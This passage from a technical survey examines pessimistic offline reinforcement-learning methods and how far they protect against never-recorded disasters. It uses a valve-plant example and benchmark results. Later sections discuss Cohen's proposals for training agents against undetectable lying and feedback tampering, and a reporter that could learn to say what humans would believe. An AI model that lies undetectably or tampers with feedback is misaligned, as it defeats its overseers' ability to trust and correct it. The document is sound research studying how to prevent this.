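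Kidambi and colleagues chose their settings by running policies in the actual environment, which for them was a simulator. To do the same without a good simulator of the plant, the engineers would have to let partly tuned controllers run the plant itself.

### A penalty that a good future can outbid

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, leave the model's predictions of the next state alone and change only the reward. For an action with predicted reward $r$ and estimated model error $u$, the planner receives

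$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

They think their method may have an advantage over MOReL because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. The method can learn behavior that its records don't contain. Given records of a simulated two-legged cheetah running, and a new reward that also counted jumping, it scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best episode in the records. Given records of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, it learned to run at a 30-degree angle, but at 90 degrees its average score was negative.

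The penalty has a guarantee of its own. Suppose $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, and $\lambda=\gamma\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The penalised value is then never above the true value, and the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V^{\hat\pi}\ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\big\{V^{\pi}-2\lambda\,\bar u(\pi)\big\}$$

where $\bar u(\pi)$ is the average estimated error along the policy's path in the learned model. The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the estimated error is small.

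With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards up to 1, the theory gives $\lambda = 99$. Yu and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 5 on the standard robot benchmarks. Their practical $u$ has different units from the theorem's, so these values of $\lambda$ aren't directly comparable, but the size of $\lambda$ matters a great deal.

Suppose the learned model predicts 0.8 for opening both valves for one step, which brings the plant to a familiar-looking setting that pays 0.6 per step from then on. Keeping to one valve is worth 0.5. The value of the plan depends on whether the detector reports that the model could be completely wrong about the joint opening ($u = 1$) or that it is certainly right ($u = 0$):

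| Method | Value if $u = 1$ | Value if $u = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.602 | 0.602 |
| MOPO with $\lambda = 5$ | 0.552 | 0.602 |
| MOPO with $\lambda = 99$ | −0.388 | 0.602 |
| MOReL with $\kappa = 0$ | 0.008 | 0.602 |
| Exact agent with $\mu_E$ in its set | 0 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 5$, the controller opens both valves even when $u$ is at its maximum. It incurs the penalty once and then gains an extra 0.1 per step forever. Only a $\lambda$ above 10.2 would stop it, and larger future gains would raise that threshold. The theoretical $\lambda$ is just large enough to offset any future rewards, because discounted rewards after the first step total at most 99. MOReL doesn't have this problem, because its halt state rules out any later gains.

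Now suppose the detector correctly reports an error of at most 10%. With $\lambda = 99$, the plan's value is about 0.503, so the controller opens both valves. All the theorem's assumptions hold, but the controller still accepts up to a 10% chance of ruining the plant for a better average. The exact agent would reject the plan as long as $\mu_E$ stayed in its posterior set.

### When every network agrees

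If the detector reports no error, neither method does anything, whatever the values of $\kappa$ and $\lambda$. This happens in the three-weight model, where every member makes the same prediction for opening both valves, so the controller opens both.

The more varied ensemble does little better. A penalty on its standard deviation would need a $\lambda$ of about 15 to stop the controller, and even then it would only stop a plan that keeps both valves open and so is penalized at every step.

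Each of Yu and colleagues' networks predicts an average outcome and the amount of random noise around it. Their error estimate, $u$, is the largest noise level any network predicts, rather than the disagreement between networks. In the plant, every recorded step had a reward of exactly 0.5, so the networks learn that there is almost no noise, and nothing in the records makes them predict more for the joint opening. When Yu and colleagues tried disagreement instead, it worked about equally well on two standard tasks and somewhat worse on the jumping and angled-running tasks.

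*MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization* acknowledges that its uncertainty estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and warns that a policy may behave unpredictably in new situations if the estimates are unreliable there. Even so, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for real robots.

### How well the penalties track real errors

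Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six penalties, including MOReL's and MOPO's, with the learned models' actual errors. They trained policies with no penalty, picked five whose returns the model badly overestimated, and replayed the imagined steps of those policies in the simulator to see what would really have happened.

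The ensemble's standard deviation did best overall. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.79 for the hopper and 0.61 for the cheetah, where 1 would be a perfect ranking of the steps. For the cheetah, the correlation was 0.82 on data recorded by other policies. The detector is meant to flag the steps of a policy that exploits the model, but at least for the cheetah, it was less reliable on those steps.

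Lu and colleagues also noticed that the model's error didn't build up steadily during a rollout. It jumped at certain steps and could then recover. They labelled the largest errors as spikes and tested how well each penalty picked them out. These are the results for the ensemble's standard deviation:

| Steps labelled as spikes | Chance that a spike gets a higher penalty than an ordinary step | Average precision |
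|---|---|---|
| Largest 10% of errors | 90% | 0.55 |
| Largest 5% | 91% | 0.40 |
| Largest 1% | 93% | 0.25 |

Average precision is roughly the share of flagged steps that are real spikes, averaged over strict and loose thresholds. At 1%, random flagging would score about 0.01, so 0.25 is far better than chance, but most of the alarms are false. Some of the fall from 0.55 is unavoidable because rarer events are harder to flag without false alarms. At 1%, MOReL's penalty scored 0.26 and MOPO's 0.20.

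To catch nearly every spike, engineers would have to accept many needless halts, and the hopper results show how much such halts can hurt performance. A spike that happens once in a hundred steps is also common compared with the events the safety theorem is about.

The penalties were better at detecting the model's errors than at detecting steps unlike the records, and some steps far from the data got low penalties. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be why model-based methods succeed, because a model can be right about things that are not in its data. For the plant, low disagreement about a new action could reflect a real regularity or a mistake that all the networks share, and the detector can't distinguish between them.

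The best penalty size was also hard to predict. When Lu and colleagues tuned their method separately for each of 12 datasets, the best $\lambda$ for the ensemble's standard deviation ranged from about 1 to 37. Tuning raised the average score from 34 to 65, so the choice matters even for ordinary performance.

### Failure with a perfect model

If the penalties work by correcting for model errors, a model with no errors should do at least as well. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself. Every penalty based on model error then becomes zero. They compared MOBILE, the strongest method with such a penalty at the time, with their own method, RAVL:

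| Records | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mediocre skill | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, mediocre skill | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, mediocre and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause is the short rollouts. A learned model's errors accumulate, so these methods usually simulate only a few steps from each recorded state and use a critic to estimate the value of everything after that. Some states can appear only at the last simulated step. Training uses the critic's values for those states as targets but never corrects them, so the policy learns to move toward any whose values are too high.

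Suppose the pipe bursts on the sixth step after both valves open, and the rollouts are five steps long. Every rollout starts from a recorded state, where at most one valve is open, so it ends before the pipe can burst. The burst therefore never appears in training, even if the world-model would predict it perfectly. A planner with an accurate world-model can still open both valves because the critic assigns a high value to the state just before the burst.

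In a small test environment, Sims and colleagues fixed the problem by supplying the correct value at 0.4% of the states that came up in training. RAVL doesn't have access to correct values, so it trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates, as SAC-N does.

Sims and colleagues found that the usual penalties tend to be high where the value estimates of RAVL's critics differ. They conclude that on these benchmarks the penalties mostly prevented runaway value estimates by accident. If so, good scores for MOPO and its successors are weak evidence that disagreement can detect a false world-model. Sims and colleagues add that the learned models for these benchmarks are already very accurate, and that model errors could matter more elsewhere. Their result may apply less to MOReL as Kidambi and colleagues ran it, with a planning horizon of 400 or 500 steps.

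### The case against conservatism

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether offline learners need pessimism. Their method, NEUBAY, treats an ensemble of learned models as a posterior and maximises the average return over it. The policy takes the whole history as input, so after deployment it can try an uncertain action and adjust to the result.

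They illustrate this with a two-armed slot machine. One arm pays out half the time, and the records contain only pulls of that arm. The ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about the other arm, so a learner with a large enough penalty never pulls it. NEUBAY tries the new arm briefly and then keeps to whichever arm is better. Over 100 pulls, this loses a little when the new arm is worse and gains a lot when it is better.

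The example assumes that a bad pull affects the reward from only that pull. If opening both valves might yield a reward of 0.8 forever or ruin the plant forever, an agent that maximises the average opens them whenever the chance of ruin is below 37.5%, and it cannot adjust afterwards. The exact pessimistic agent need not stay with the familiar arm forever, because it can defer to a mentor who tries the new one.

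NEUBAY controls overestimated values with long rollouts. After $H$ imagined steps, the critic's estimate is weighted by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. Its rollouts routinely last between 64 and 512 steps, and versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values.

Like MOReL, NEUBAY cuts a rollout short where the ensemble disagrees too much. MOReL then predicts a disaster, whereas NEUBAY uses the critic's ordinary estimate of the future, so the two could flag the same action and reach opposite decisions about it.

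Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from two benchmark collections. It performed about as well overall as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven datasets. It did best on datasets where the recorded behaviour was poor, or mediocre and moderately varied. This is good evidence that offline learners can earn high average rewards without a pessimistic penalty.

Ni and colleagues' results are much weaker evidence about rare disasters. They assume that the learner already knows the rule for when an episode ends. For a walking robot, that rule can include falling over, so the learner doesn't have to infer the main disaster from records that lack it. The scores are also averages over simulated episodes, and a robot that falls starts the next episode upright. Even 1,000 test runs without a disaster would only show, with 95% confidence, that the disaster rate is below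 about 0.3% per run, and they would provide no evidence about dangers that the simulator leaves out.

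## Searching for the worst model that still fits the data

MOReL's halt state protects the plant only if the learned models disagree about opening both valves. In the three-weight model they never do, because ordinary training leaves $w_{AB}$ at 0 in every network. But if the engineers also trained the model to predict low reward for opening both valves, $w_{AB}$ could fall to −1. The model would then predict zero reward for that action and still fit the single-valve records exactly as well as before.

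Several methods train a world-model this way, against the policy that will be judged in it. Researchers call such a model an adversary.

### Why a search can find what a sample misses

For a given policy $\pi$, the search looks for the model that solves

$$\min_{\nu}\ V^{\pi}_{\nu}\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\nu)\ \le\ \min_{\nu'}L(\nu')+\zeta$$

where $L(\nu)$ is the negative natural logarithm of the model's prior weight times the probability it gave to the whole record. A model passes if its posterior weight is at least $e^{-\zeta}$ times that of the heaviest model. The slack $\zeta$ therefore does the work of $\beta$, and a larger $\zeta$ makes the agent more pessimistic.

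In the 20-bit case, lifetime safety with 99% probability required the set to include every model with a weight above about $4.8\times10^{-9}$. No model has a weight above 1, so a slack of 19.2 is enough. If $\mu_E$ were half as likely, random sampling would need twice as many draws, but the slack would need to grow by only 0.7.

A model in the set can still be hard to find, and for an arbitrary list of programs the search might be no faster than checking them one by one. Searching helps a great deal when the models have adjustable weights and the predicted reward changes smoothly with them. In the three-weight model with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for $w_{AB}$, an ensemble needed about 10 million members for a good chance that one would predict less than 0.5 for both valves. Gradient descent on the predicted reward gets there by lowering $w_{AB}$ step by step. This doesn't worsen the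 fit to the records, and the prior adds only 12.5 to $L$ by the time the prediction reaches 0.5. With a slack of 19.2, the search can continue down to about 0.38, and the controller keeps to one valve.

If the search finds a permitted model in which the plan ends badly, the plan's pessimistic value is no higher than its value in that model. Failing to find such a model doesn't show that none exists, because the optimiser may have missed it.

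### The version-space guarantee

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, analyse an idealised version of this search. Their method fits a model $\hat P$ to the records, keeps every model in a class $\mathcal M$ that stays close to $\hat P$ on the recorded steps, and picks the policy with the best worst case:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal M_D}V^{\pi}_P,\qquad \mathcal M_D=\big\{P\in\mathcal M:\ \mathbb E_D\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat P,P)^2\big]\le\xi\big\}$$

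Here TV is the total variation distance from MOReL's theorem, and $\mathcal M_D$ is called the version space. The average covers only recorded steps, so a model in $\mathcal M_D$ can predict anything about opening both valves.

If the true model is in $\mathcal M$ and $\xi$ is about $\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/n$ for $n$ records, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every comparison policy $\pi^*$,

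$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ \frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\ln(c'|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants, and the values are plain discounted sums without the factor $(1-\gamma)$.

The proof relies on the true model being in the version space, which holds with high probability. No policy's worst case is then better than its true value. The chosen policy has the best worst case, so its true value is at least the worst case of $\pi^*$. It therefore falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most the difference between the true value of $\pi^*$ and its worst case.

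The number $C_{\pi^*}$ compares how wrong a model can be on the steps that $\pi^*$ takes with how wrong it is on the recorded steps. If the class contains a model that is right about single valves and wrong about the pair, $C_{\pi^*}$ is infinite for any policy that opens both, and the theorem gives no guarantee of matching that policy. The bound is loose even for a policy that the records cover perfectly ($C_{\pi^*}=1$). With a million models, $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=1\%$ and the constants set to 1, it takes about 18 million records to bring the bound on the shortfall down to 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

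This guarantee is again about average reward, but the version space itself has a property closer to what the safety proof requires. Suppose $\mathcal M$ contains the disaster version of the true model for event $E$. Because the two agree on every recorded step, the disaster version passes the test whenever the true model does, however improbable that version is. An exact search would then give any plan that causes $E$ the value it has in the disaster version. However, adding disaster versions for a million events enlarges the class, raising $\ln|\mathcal M|$ by about 14, which loosens the constraint for everything else. The guarantee also covers only one fixed set of records, not an agent's whole lifetime.

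The result depends heavily on how the constraint measures fit. With 20,000 records and the same settings, the limit $\xi$ is about 0.0009. Because the distance is squared, the constraint allows a model in which every single-valve step has a 3% chance of ruining the plant, even though the probability of 20,000 safe steps would then be about $10^{-265}$. Under that model, keeping to one valve is worth only 0.13 instead of 0.5. Uehara and Sun's second version limits the average loss of log-likelihood instead. With the same limit, the largest permitted chance of ruin is 0.09% per step, and keeping to one valve is worth 0.46.

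The likelihood version looks much better for the plant, but Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that two lemmas in the analysis of that version are incorrect. They prove their own guarantee for a similar constraint based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Uehara and Sun also show that assumptions about structure can reduce the data needed. In a factored world, each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the present one, and the records need to cover each small group separately. Suppose the pressure in pipe A depends only on valve A, and the pressure in pipe B only on valve B. Records of each valve alone then cover both pipes, and no model in the class that fits those records can predict danger from the combination. But if the pipes share a pump, the class excludes the true model,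 and the search misses the danger just as the additive model did.

Uehara and Sun acknowledge that the constrained max-min step is not computationally efficient. Their alternative draws a fresh model from the posterior before each small improvement to the policy, and its guarantee holds on average over the prior. This brings back the sampling problem, because in the 20-bit case 2,000 draws would have only about a 0.1% chance of including $\mu_E$.

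### How RAMBO trains its adversary

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turn the constrained problem into something a neural network can do. They replace the hard limit on fit with a weighted sum, so the world-model $\hat T_\phi$ minimises

$$\mathcal L_\phi=\lambda V^{\pi}_\phi-\mathbb E_{D}\big[\log \hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\big]$$

The second term is the ordinary loss for predicting the records. The first lowers the policy's value inside the model. To work out how the value depends on the model's weights $\phi$, they use

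$$\nabla_\phi V^\pi_\phi=\mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma V^\pi_\phi(s')-Q^\pi_\phi(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log\hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\Big]$$

The average is over imagined steps. The update makes an imagined outcome less likely if it is better than the critic's estimate for that action, and more likely if it is worse.

1. Train seven networks on the records in the ordinary way and keep the best five.
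2. Imagine rollouts of two or five steps from recorded states, following the current policy.
3. Update the policy and critic 1,000 times, on an equal mix of recorded and imagined steps.
4. Update the five networks 1,000 times with the loss above.
5. Go back to step 2, for 2,000 rounds in total.

In the three-weight model, the policy would begin by opening both valves, since the fitted networks predict a reward of 1.0. The imagined steps would then include opening both valves, and the model updates would lower $w_{AB}$ until the policy went back to opening one valve.

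RAMBO has an advantage over an ensemble. With ten valves and 45 untested pairs, a controller with ten random networks could choose one of the about eight pairs that no network happened to give a low value. RAMBO's updates lower the predicted value of whichever pair the policy tries next. But they mostly stop once the policy no longer chooses that pair, which may leave the value of opening two valves together just below 0.5 rather than at 0. If a fault then made it impossible to open a single valve and the button was worth 0.4, the controller would open both valves.

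Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-dimensional action and records that cover only the range from −0.3 to 0.3. An ordinary model extrapolated upwards, and the policy trained in it chose an action near 1. After 15 rounds of adversarial training, the model still predicted outcomes accurately for the recorded actions but predicted low outcomes outside the range, and the policy chose about 0.3. The search replaced a confident extrapolation with a pessimistic prediction, as the valve example requires. It used $\lambda=0.03$, a hundred times the value the researchers used for the robots.

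### What the search can't reach

RAMBO's networks predict a bell curve for the next state and reward. Training can shift the whole curve toward worse outcomes, but one curve can't represent an action that is usually fine and occasionally ruinous. It also can't represent a permanent loss unless the state includes whether the plant is ruined.

A network with a separate outcome for ruin would have a different problem, because the slope that training follows is proportional to the probability the network already gives that outcome. Suppose ordinary training has reduced that probability to one in a billion. At 256 imagined steps per model update, a full run uses about 512 million steps, so even if every one opened both valves, there would be only a 40% chance of seeing ruin at least once. Gradient descent would probably never reach the disaster, even though it would be in the permitted set.

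Short rollouts limit the search further. A five-step rollout ends before a burst on the sixth step, so the adversary has to find an earlier change that lowers the critic's estimate.

The fit term can also work against pessimism when danger lies close to the data. In the example of the pipe that bursts at 90% of capacity, the records go up to 89%, so the network's output has to drop sharply between two nearly identical inputs. Scherlis and Belrose's poisoned classifier shows that training can produce contorted functions, but they trained it on examples chosen to make it fail. With a small $\lambda$, a smooth network may fit the records and still predict good outcomes just beyond them.

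### Results with the adversary on and off

Across 12 datasets from the D4RL robot benchmark, RAMBO averaged 69 points, compared with 64 for both MOReL and conservative Q-learning. With $\lambda=0$ and the same rollout lengths, it averaged 58. So the adversarial term does seem to help overall, but the individual results are much less tidy. These are the scores with five-step rollouts:

| Records | Adversary on ($\lambda=0.0003$) | Adversary off ($\lambda=0$) |
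|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre skill | 92.8 | 47.5 |
| Hopper, everything tried while learning | 93.5 | 36.7 |
| Cheetah, mediocre skill | 77.6 | 75.5 |
| Walker, mediocre skill | 76.8 | 86.9 |
| Walker, everything tried while learning | 62.1 | 85.0 |

Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each dataset and reported the best, which is common practice. On 8 of the 18 datasets, four with walking or running robots and four with mazes, the best setting had the adversary switched off. RAMBO's headline score includes these 8 results, which aren't evidence for worst-case search. On the mazes, RAMBO averaged 11 points, while the best method without a world-model averaged 63.

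If the engineers tune $\lambda$ in a simulator that leaves out the danger, they could end up with a weak setting, as with the penalty in conservative Q-learning. The weakest setting, $\lambda=0$, gives them an ordinary model-based learner with no pessimism. Rigter and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no simulator and selects settings with low, stable value estimates. It scored a few points lower on average and also selected $\lambda=0$ for several datasets.

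### Setting the strength of the adversary

Rigter and colleagues noticed that a large $\lambda$ can make training unstable and the values extremely negative, while a very small one has no effect. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, measured how narrow the useful range is. On one cheetah dataset, the critic's values hardly differed between $\lambda=0$, 0.0003 and 0.005. They became very negative at 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.1 the gradients also exploded.

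The three-weight model suggests why. Nothing in the records limits $w_{AB}$, so while the policy still opens both valves, each update can lower the prediction further, below 0 and without limit. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this because its rewards can't go below 0. Clipping the predicted reward would give RAMBO the same lower limit in the plant, though the engineers would still have to choose $\lambda$.

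Qiao and colleagues' method, ROMI, uses a different form of pessimism. For each recorded step, it considers all states within a distance $\xi$ of the one that followed, finds the lowest value among them, and trains the model to predict next states with about that value. A second training loop reweights the records to keep the predictions realistic. The critic's values stayed stable for $\xi$ from 0.01 to 10 and fell steadily as $\xi$ grew. Across 12 datasets, ROMI averaged 79 points and RAMBO averaged 67.

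But ROMI applies its pessimism only to recorded actions, and relies on the network to generalise it to others. Suppose it lowers the predicted value of each single-valve step by 0.1. An additive model then predicts 0.4 for opening one valve and 0.8 for opening both, so the controller still opens both. A larger $\xi$ doesn't change this ranking until both predictions reach 0. ROMI is easier to control partly because it no longer searches freely outside the data, which is where the disaster hypothesis differs from the truth.

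Chen and colleagues keep the free search and try to solve the constrained problem properly. Their method, ROMBRL, adjusts the weight on the fit constraint during training, raising it when the model strays too far from the records and lowering it when the model is well within the limit. It also treats training as a game in which the policy moves first, so each policy update accounts for how the worst-case model would change in response. RAMBO's update treats the current model as fixed. In a test on one walker dataset, accounting for the model's response alone helped only slightly, while accounting for the change in the constraint's weight as well helped much more.

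They tested the finished policies with small random errors added to the robots' movements, equal to 5% of each change in state:

| Method | Average on nine datasets, no noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE, which penalises model error | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

RAMBO's score fell by a fifth under a small disturbance, although its training was supposed to prepare it for the worst plausible world. ROMBRL's score did not fall, which is encouraging, and it also did best on average in three fusion-control tasks in a simulator learned from real reactor data. But the disturbance is noise added at every step of every test, so robustness to it is weak evidence that an agent would cope with a single event that has never happened.

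ROMBRL still needs a limit on how far the model may deviate from the data. Chen and colleagues found that the best limit depends on the size of the disturbance the policy will face, but nobody knows that size in advance for an unprecedented event.

### Cohen's proposal for advanced AI

In his later post on safety cases, Cohen proposes the same kind of search as a way to build trustworthy AI. An agent acts in the world and collects data. An adversary learns a world-model that assigns the agent low rewards but whose loss is at most slightly worse than the best achievable. The agent then trains inside this world-model. The loss can include a complexity penalty, which would serve as the prior.

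His first safety case is about lying. Developers would supply training data in which every lie received the lowest possible reward. One model that fits this data predicts punishment only for lies that people can recognise, and another predicts it for all lies. The adversary can choose the second, so the agent learns to avoid even lies that nobody would catch. Similarly, even if the most likely model predicts punishment only for failed attempts to tamper with feedback, the adversary can choose one that predicts punishment for every attempt.

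These cases are easier than the valve example in one respect. The data contain many punished lies, and "all lies are punished" is a simple generalisation that might have substantial posterior weight, whereas the plant's records contain no accident with two open valves. But the adversary needs an internal concept of lying that still applies to lies no human could detect, which is harder to specify than valve positions that engineers can write down.

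Cohen argues that this setup removes a common cause of failure, in which a trained policy meets a situation unlike those in its training. The agent can try new actions inside the adversary's world-model and learn that they end badly. This helps if the adversary predicts bad outcomes for those actions. But the world-model now has to generalise instead of the policy, and the search that trains it can fail to find a model that predicts those outcomes, for all the reasons that apply to RAMBO.

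Cohen also applies the idea to a puzzle that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021, about getting an AI system to report what it knows. Suppose the system guards a diamond, and people train a "reporter" network on videos labelled by whether the diamond seems to be there. The reporter might learn to translate the system's own knowledge, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the video would say, in which case a clever thief could fool it. Cohen suggests either training an ensemble of reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports a theft, or using an adversarial search, which trains one reporter with a small extra penalty for answering that the diamond is safe. The adversarial search should need far fewer networks if training rarely produces a reporter that translates the system's knowledge, but it could also produce one that raises false alarms.

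Complexity determines how much slack either version needs. If researchers can make the human-imitating reporter more complicated than the honest one, the honest one gains relative weight, so a smaller slack will include it. Each additional bit of complexity reduces the slack needed by about 0.7. A smaller slack also excludes more of the absurd theories that would otherwise make the agent too cautious.

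### When every action looks fatal

The main drawback Cohen identifies is that the adversary may find a plausible disaster for every action, in which case the agent can't act. His remedy is more data, since the adversary's world must be consistent with whatever people have already found to be safe.

In the valve example, the worst model the adversary can choose becomes less pessimistic as the records show more safe openings. With a slack of 19.2, the 20-bit disaster hypothesis uses about 14.6, which leaves 4.6 for contradicting evidence. One safe joint opening by the mentor rules out certain ruin, but a model with a 99% chance of ruin is still allowed. After ten safe openings, the highest allowed chance of ruin is about 37%. If the alternative to ruin is a steady reward of 0.8, the plan is then worth just over 0.5, and the controller opens both valves itself.

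Some predictions of disaster are much harder to rule out with data. If the adversary's model can depend on the whole history, it can predict that the plant will fail at the next step whatever anybody does. This prediction fits every record so far. One more safe step refutes it, but the adversary can then predict failure at the following step instead. Only the complexity penalty ends the series, because later step numbers take more bits to write. If step $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, a slack of 19.2 permits such predictions until roughly step 200 million, which is about six years at one step per second. The exact agent would defer to its mentor throughout that time, but RAMBO's adversary can't represent these predictions at all unless the state includes a clock.

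## Asking a mentor for help when networks disagree

RAMBO has no mentor, but engineers can reintroduce one without computing an exact posterior. They let the controller act while its networks agree and have a person take over when the networks disagree. In his research agenda for AI safety, Plaut splits this into the problems of detecting an unfamiliar situation and then behaving cautiously. He notes that detection has been studied widely in areas such as image classification, but less for agents that act.

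A situation can look new, as a photo of a boot does to a network trained only on handwritten digits. It can also look familiar but have new consequences, as when two valves that have each been open thousands of times are open together for the first time. The disaster hypothesis covers both cases, but a detector that compares inputs with its training data should be much better at flagging the boot than the valves.

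### Sharing control with an expert

DAgger trains a program, the novice, by letting it share control with an expert. The expert labels every state they reach with the action it would take, and the novice retrains on all the labeled states collected so far. The novice's mistakes lead to states the expert would never have visited, which makes the data more useful, but some of those states may be dangerous.

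Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, make the novice an ensemble and let it act only if two conditions hold:

$$\|\bar a_{\text{nov}}-a_{\text{exp}}\|^2\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma^2_{\text{nov}}\le\chi$$

Here $\bar a_{\text{nov}}$ is the average of the actions the networks propose, $\sigma^2_{\text{nov}}$ is their variance, and $a_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's action. The condition on variance is called the doubt rule, and the other is the discrepancy rule. The discrepancy rule works only while an expert is supplying actions to compare with, but the doubt rule could also work later, when the program has to decide whether to ask for help.

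An earlier version, which Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) called *DropoutDAgger*, used dropout in a single network. They switched to ensembles after fitting a wavy curve to eight points with several methods. The uncertainty from an ensemble of ten networks looked more like a Gaussian process's than dropout's did.

They first tested the two rules on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks and letting the novice act in the same share of states under each rule. The doubt rule kept the novice close to states the expert had labelled. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered and often dangerous states, where its action happened to match the expert's. The second test, a simulated running cheetah, had no definition of an unsafe state, so they used the joint score of novice and expert as a proxy for safety. With five networks, the doubt rule trained a better novice for the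 same loss in joint score. Using both rules together was more cautious than using either alone.

These results depend on unfamiliar states being riskier, which is a reasonable assumption if the expert keeps well away from danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when the expert has to work close to danger. If the plant's operators run the pipe at 89% of capacity every day and it bursts at 90%, the networks agree closely at 89%, even though a small error there would burst the pipe. The discrepancy rule could help here, but only with a tight threshold, and Menda and colleagues give no method for choosing thresholds.

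The networks also disagree about what the expert would do, not about what an action would cause. In the valve example, every record shows one valve open, so ten imitators would agree to open one valve and would stay safe by copying. A controller that maximises reward has a reason to open both valves, and EnsembleDAgger doesn't test whether disagreement would stop it from doing so. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, for example in *CubeDAgger* (2025).

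### A low quantile instead of a posterior set

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which new researchers work together on short projects, tried to approximate the pessimistic agent itself. Cohen was their research mentor. They replaced the posterior set with a distribution over the value of each action. Their method, DistQL, rates an action by a low quantile of its distribution instead of the average.

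Suppose the distribution for opening both valves puts 97% of its probability on 0.8 and 3% on 0. The controller opens both valves if it uses the 5% quantile, which is 0.8, but only one if it uses the 2% quantile, which is 0. The exact agent makes the same choices at $\beta=0.95$ and $\beta=0.98$, respectively. In the 20-bit case, the quantile level would have to be below about $4.8\times10^{-7}$, and the learned distribution would have to be accurate that far into its tail.

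The team tested DistQL in a small grid with random rewards and movements. Stepping over the edge gave zero reward forever, so the world really contained the disaster that $\mu_E$ predicts. The agent never fell off, eventually stopped asking its mentor, and did better than the mentor, which moved at random but safely.

This is encouraging, but in a finite grid the learner can keep a separate entry for every move in every square. A neural network could generalise from safe moves and treat an untried step over the edge as safe too. For larger problems, the team planned to estimate the quantile with gated linear networks, starting with balancing a pole on a cart. In their summary, they describe this as ongoing work and report no results.

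*Pessimistic Agents*, j-bernardi's code repository for the project, lists three guarantees: the agent eventually outperforms its mentor, eventually stops asking for help, and avoids unprecedented events with a probability as high as the user likes. These are close to what Cohen and Hutter proved for the exact agent, though that agent may never stop asking completely. The repository separates the faithful version from approximations meant for realistic problems, and the grid result doesn't extend the proof to those approximations.

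### Digits, boots and letters

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested whether an agent can work out for itself which action is safe. They trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Ten actions each named a digit and earned 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. An eleventh action, which the researchers thought of as asking for help, always earned 0.25. They then showed the agent images of clothing and letters, without telling it that these were new or that the eleventh action was safe.

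*Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), an earlier version of the work, explains why an ensemble might choose the eleventh action. All the networks predict a reward of 0.25 for that action, whatever the image. Their predictions for labelling a boot "7" differ, so the lowest of them can easily be below 0.25.

The algorithm builds its policy over 100 rounds. In each round, it draws $N$ networks, finds the $k$ under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy against their average. The most cautious version used the single worst of 20 networks, so it needed an ensemble of 2,000. It asked for help on less than 2% of ordinary digits. Its behaviour on new images depended heavily on how the algorithm chose the worst network:

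| The worst network is the one that scores lowest | Asked for help on clothing | Asked for help on letters |
|---|---|---|
| On average over the whole image set | 29% | At most 6% |
| On the single image being judged | 89% | 68% |

An agent without this caution asked for help about 2% of the time on clothing and 1% on letters. The method therefore works well when new inputs look different from familiar ones, provided the worst case is taken separately for each situation, because averaging over many images hides the network that is most pessimistic about any one of them. The letters the cautious agent didn't ask about were usually ones that resemble digits, such as "o" and "s".

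The cautious agents also found less obvious safe actions. In another task, naming digit $a$ earned $a+1$ if correct and lost $(a+2)/9$ if wrong. Guessing "9" could gain 10 or lose about 1.2, while guessing "0" could gain 1 or lose about 0.2. On unfamiliar images, the cautious agents tended to choose lower digits. The researchers then added a help action that was sometimes unavailable, with a penalty for choosing it at those times. The cautious agents never chose it when it was unavailable.

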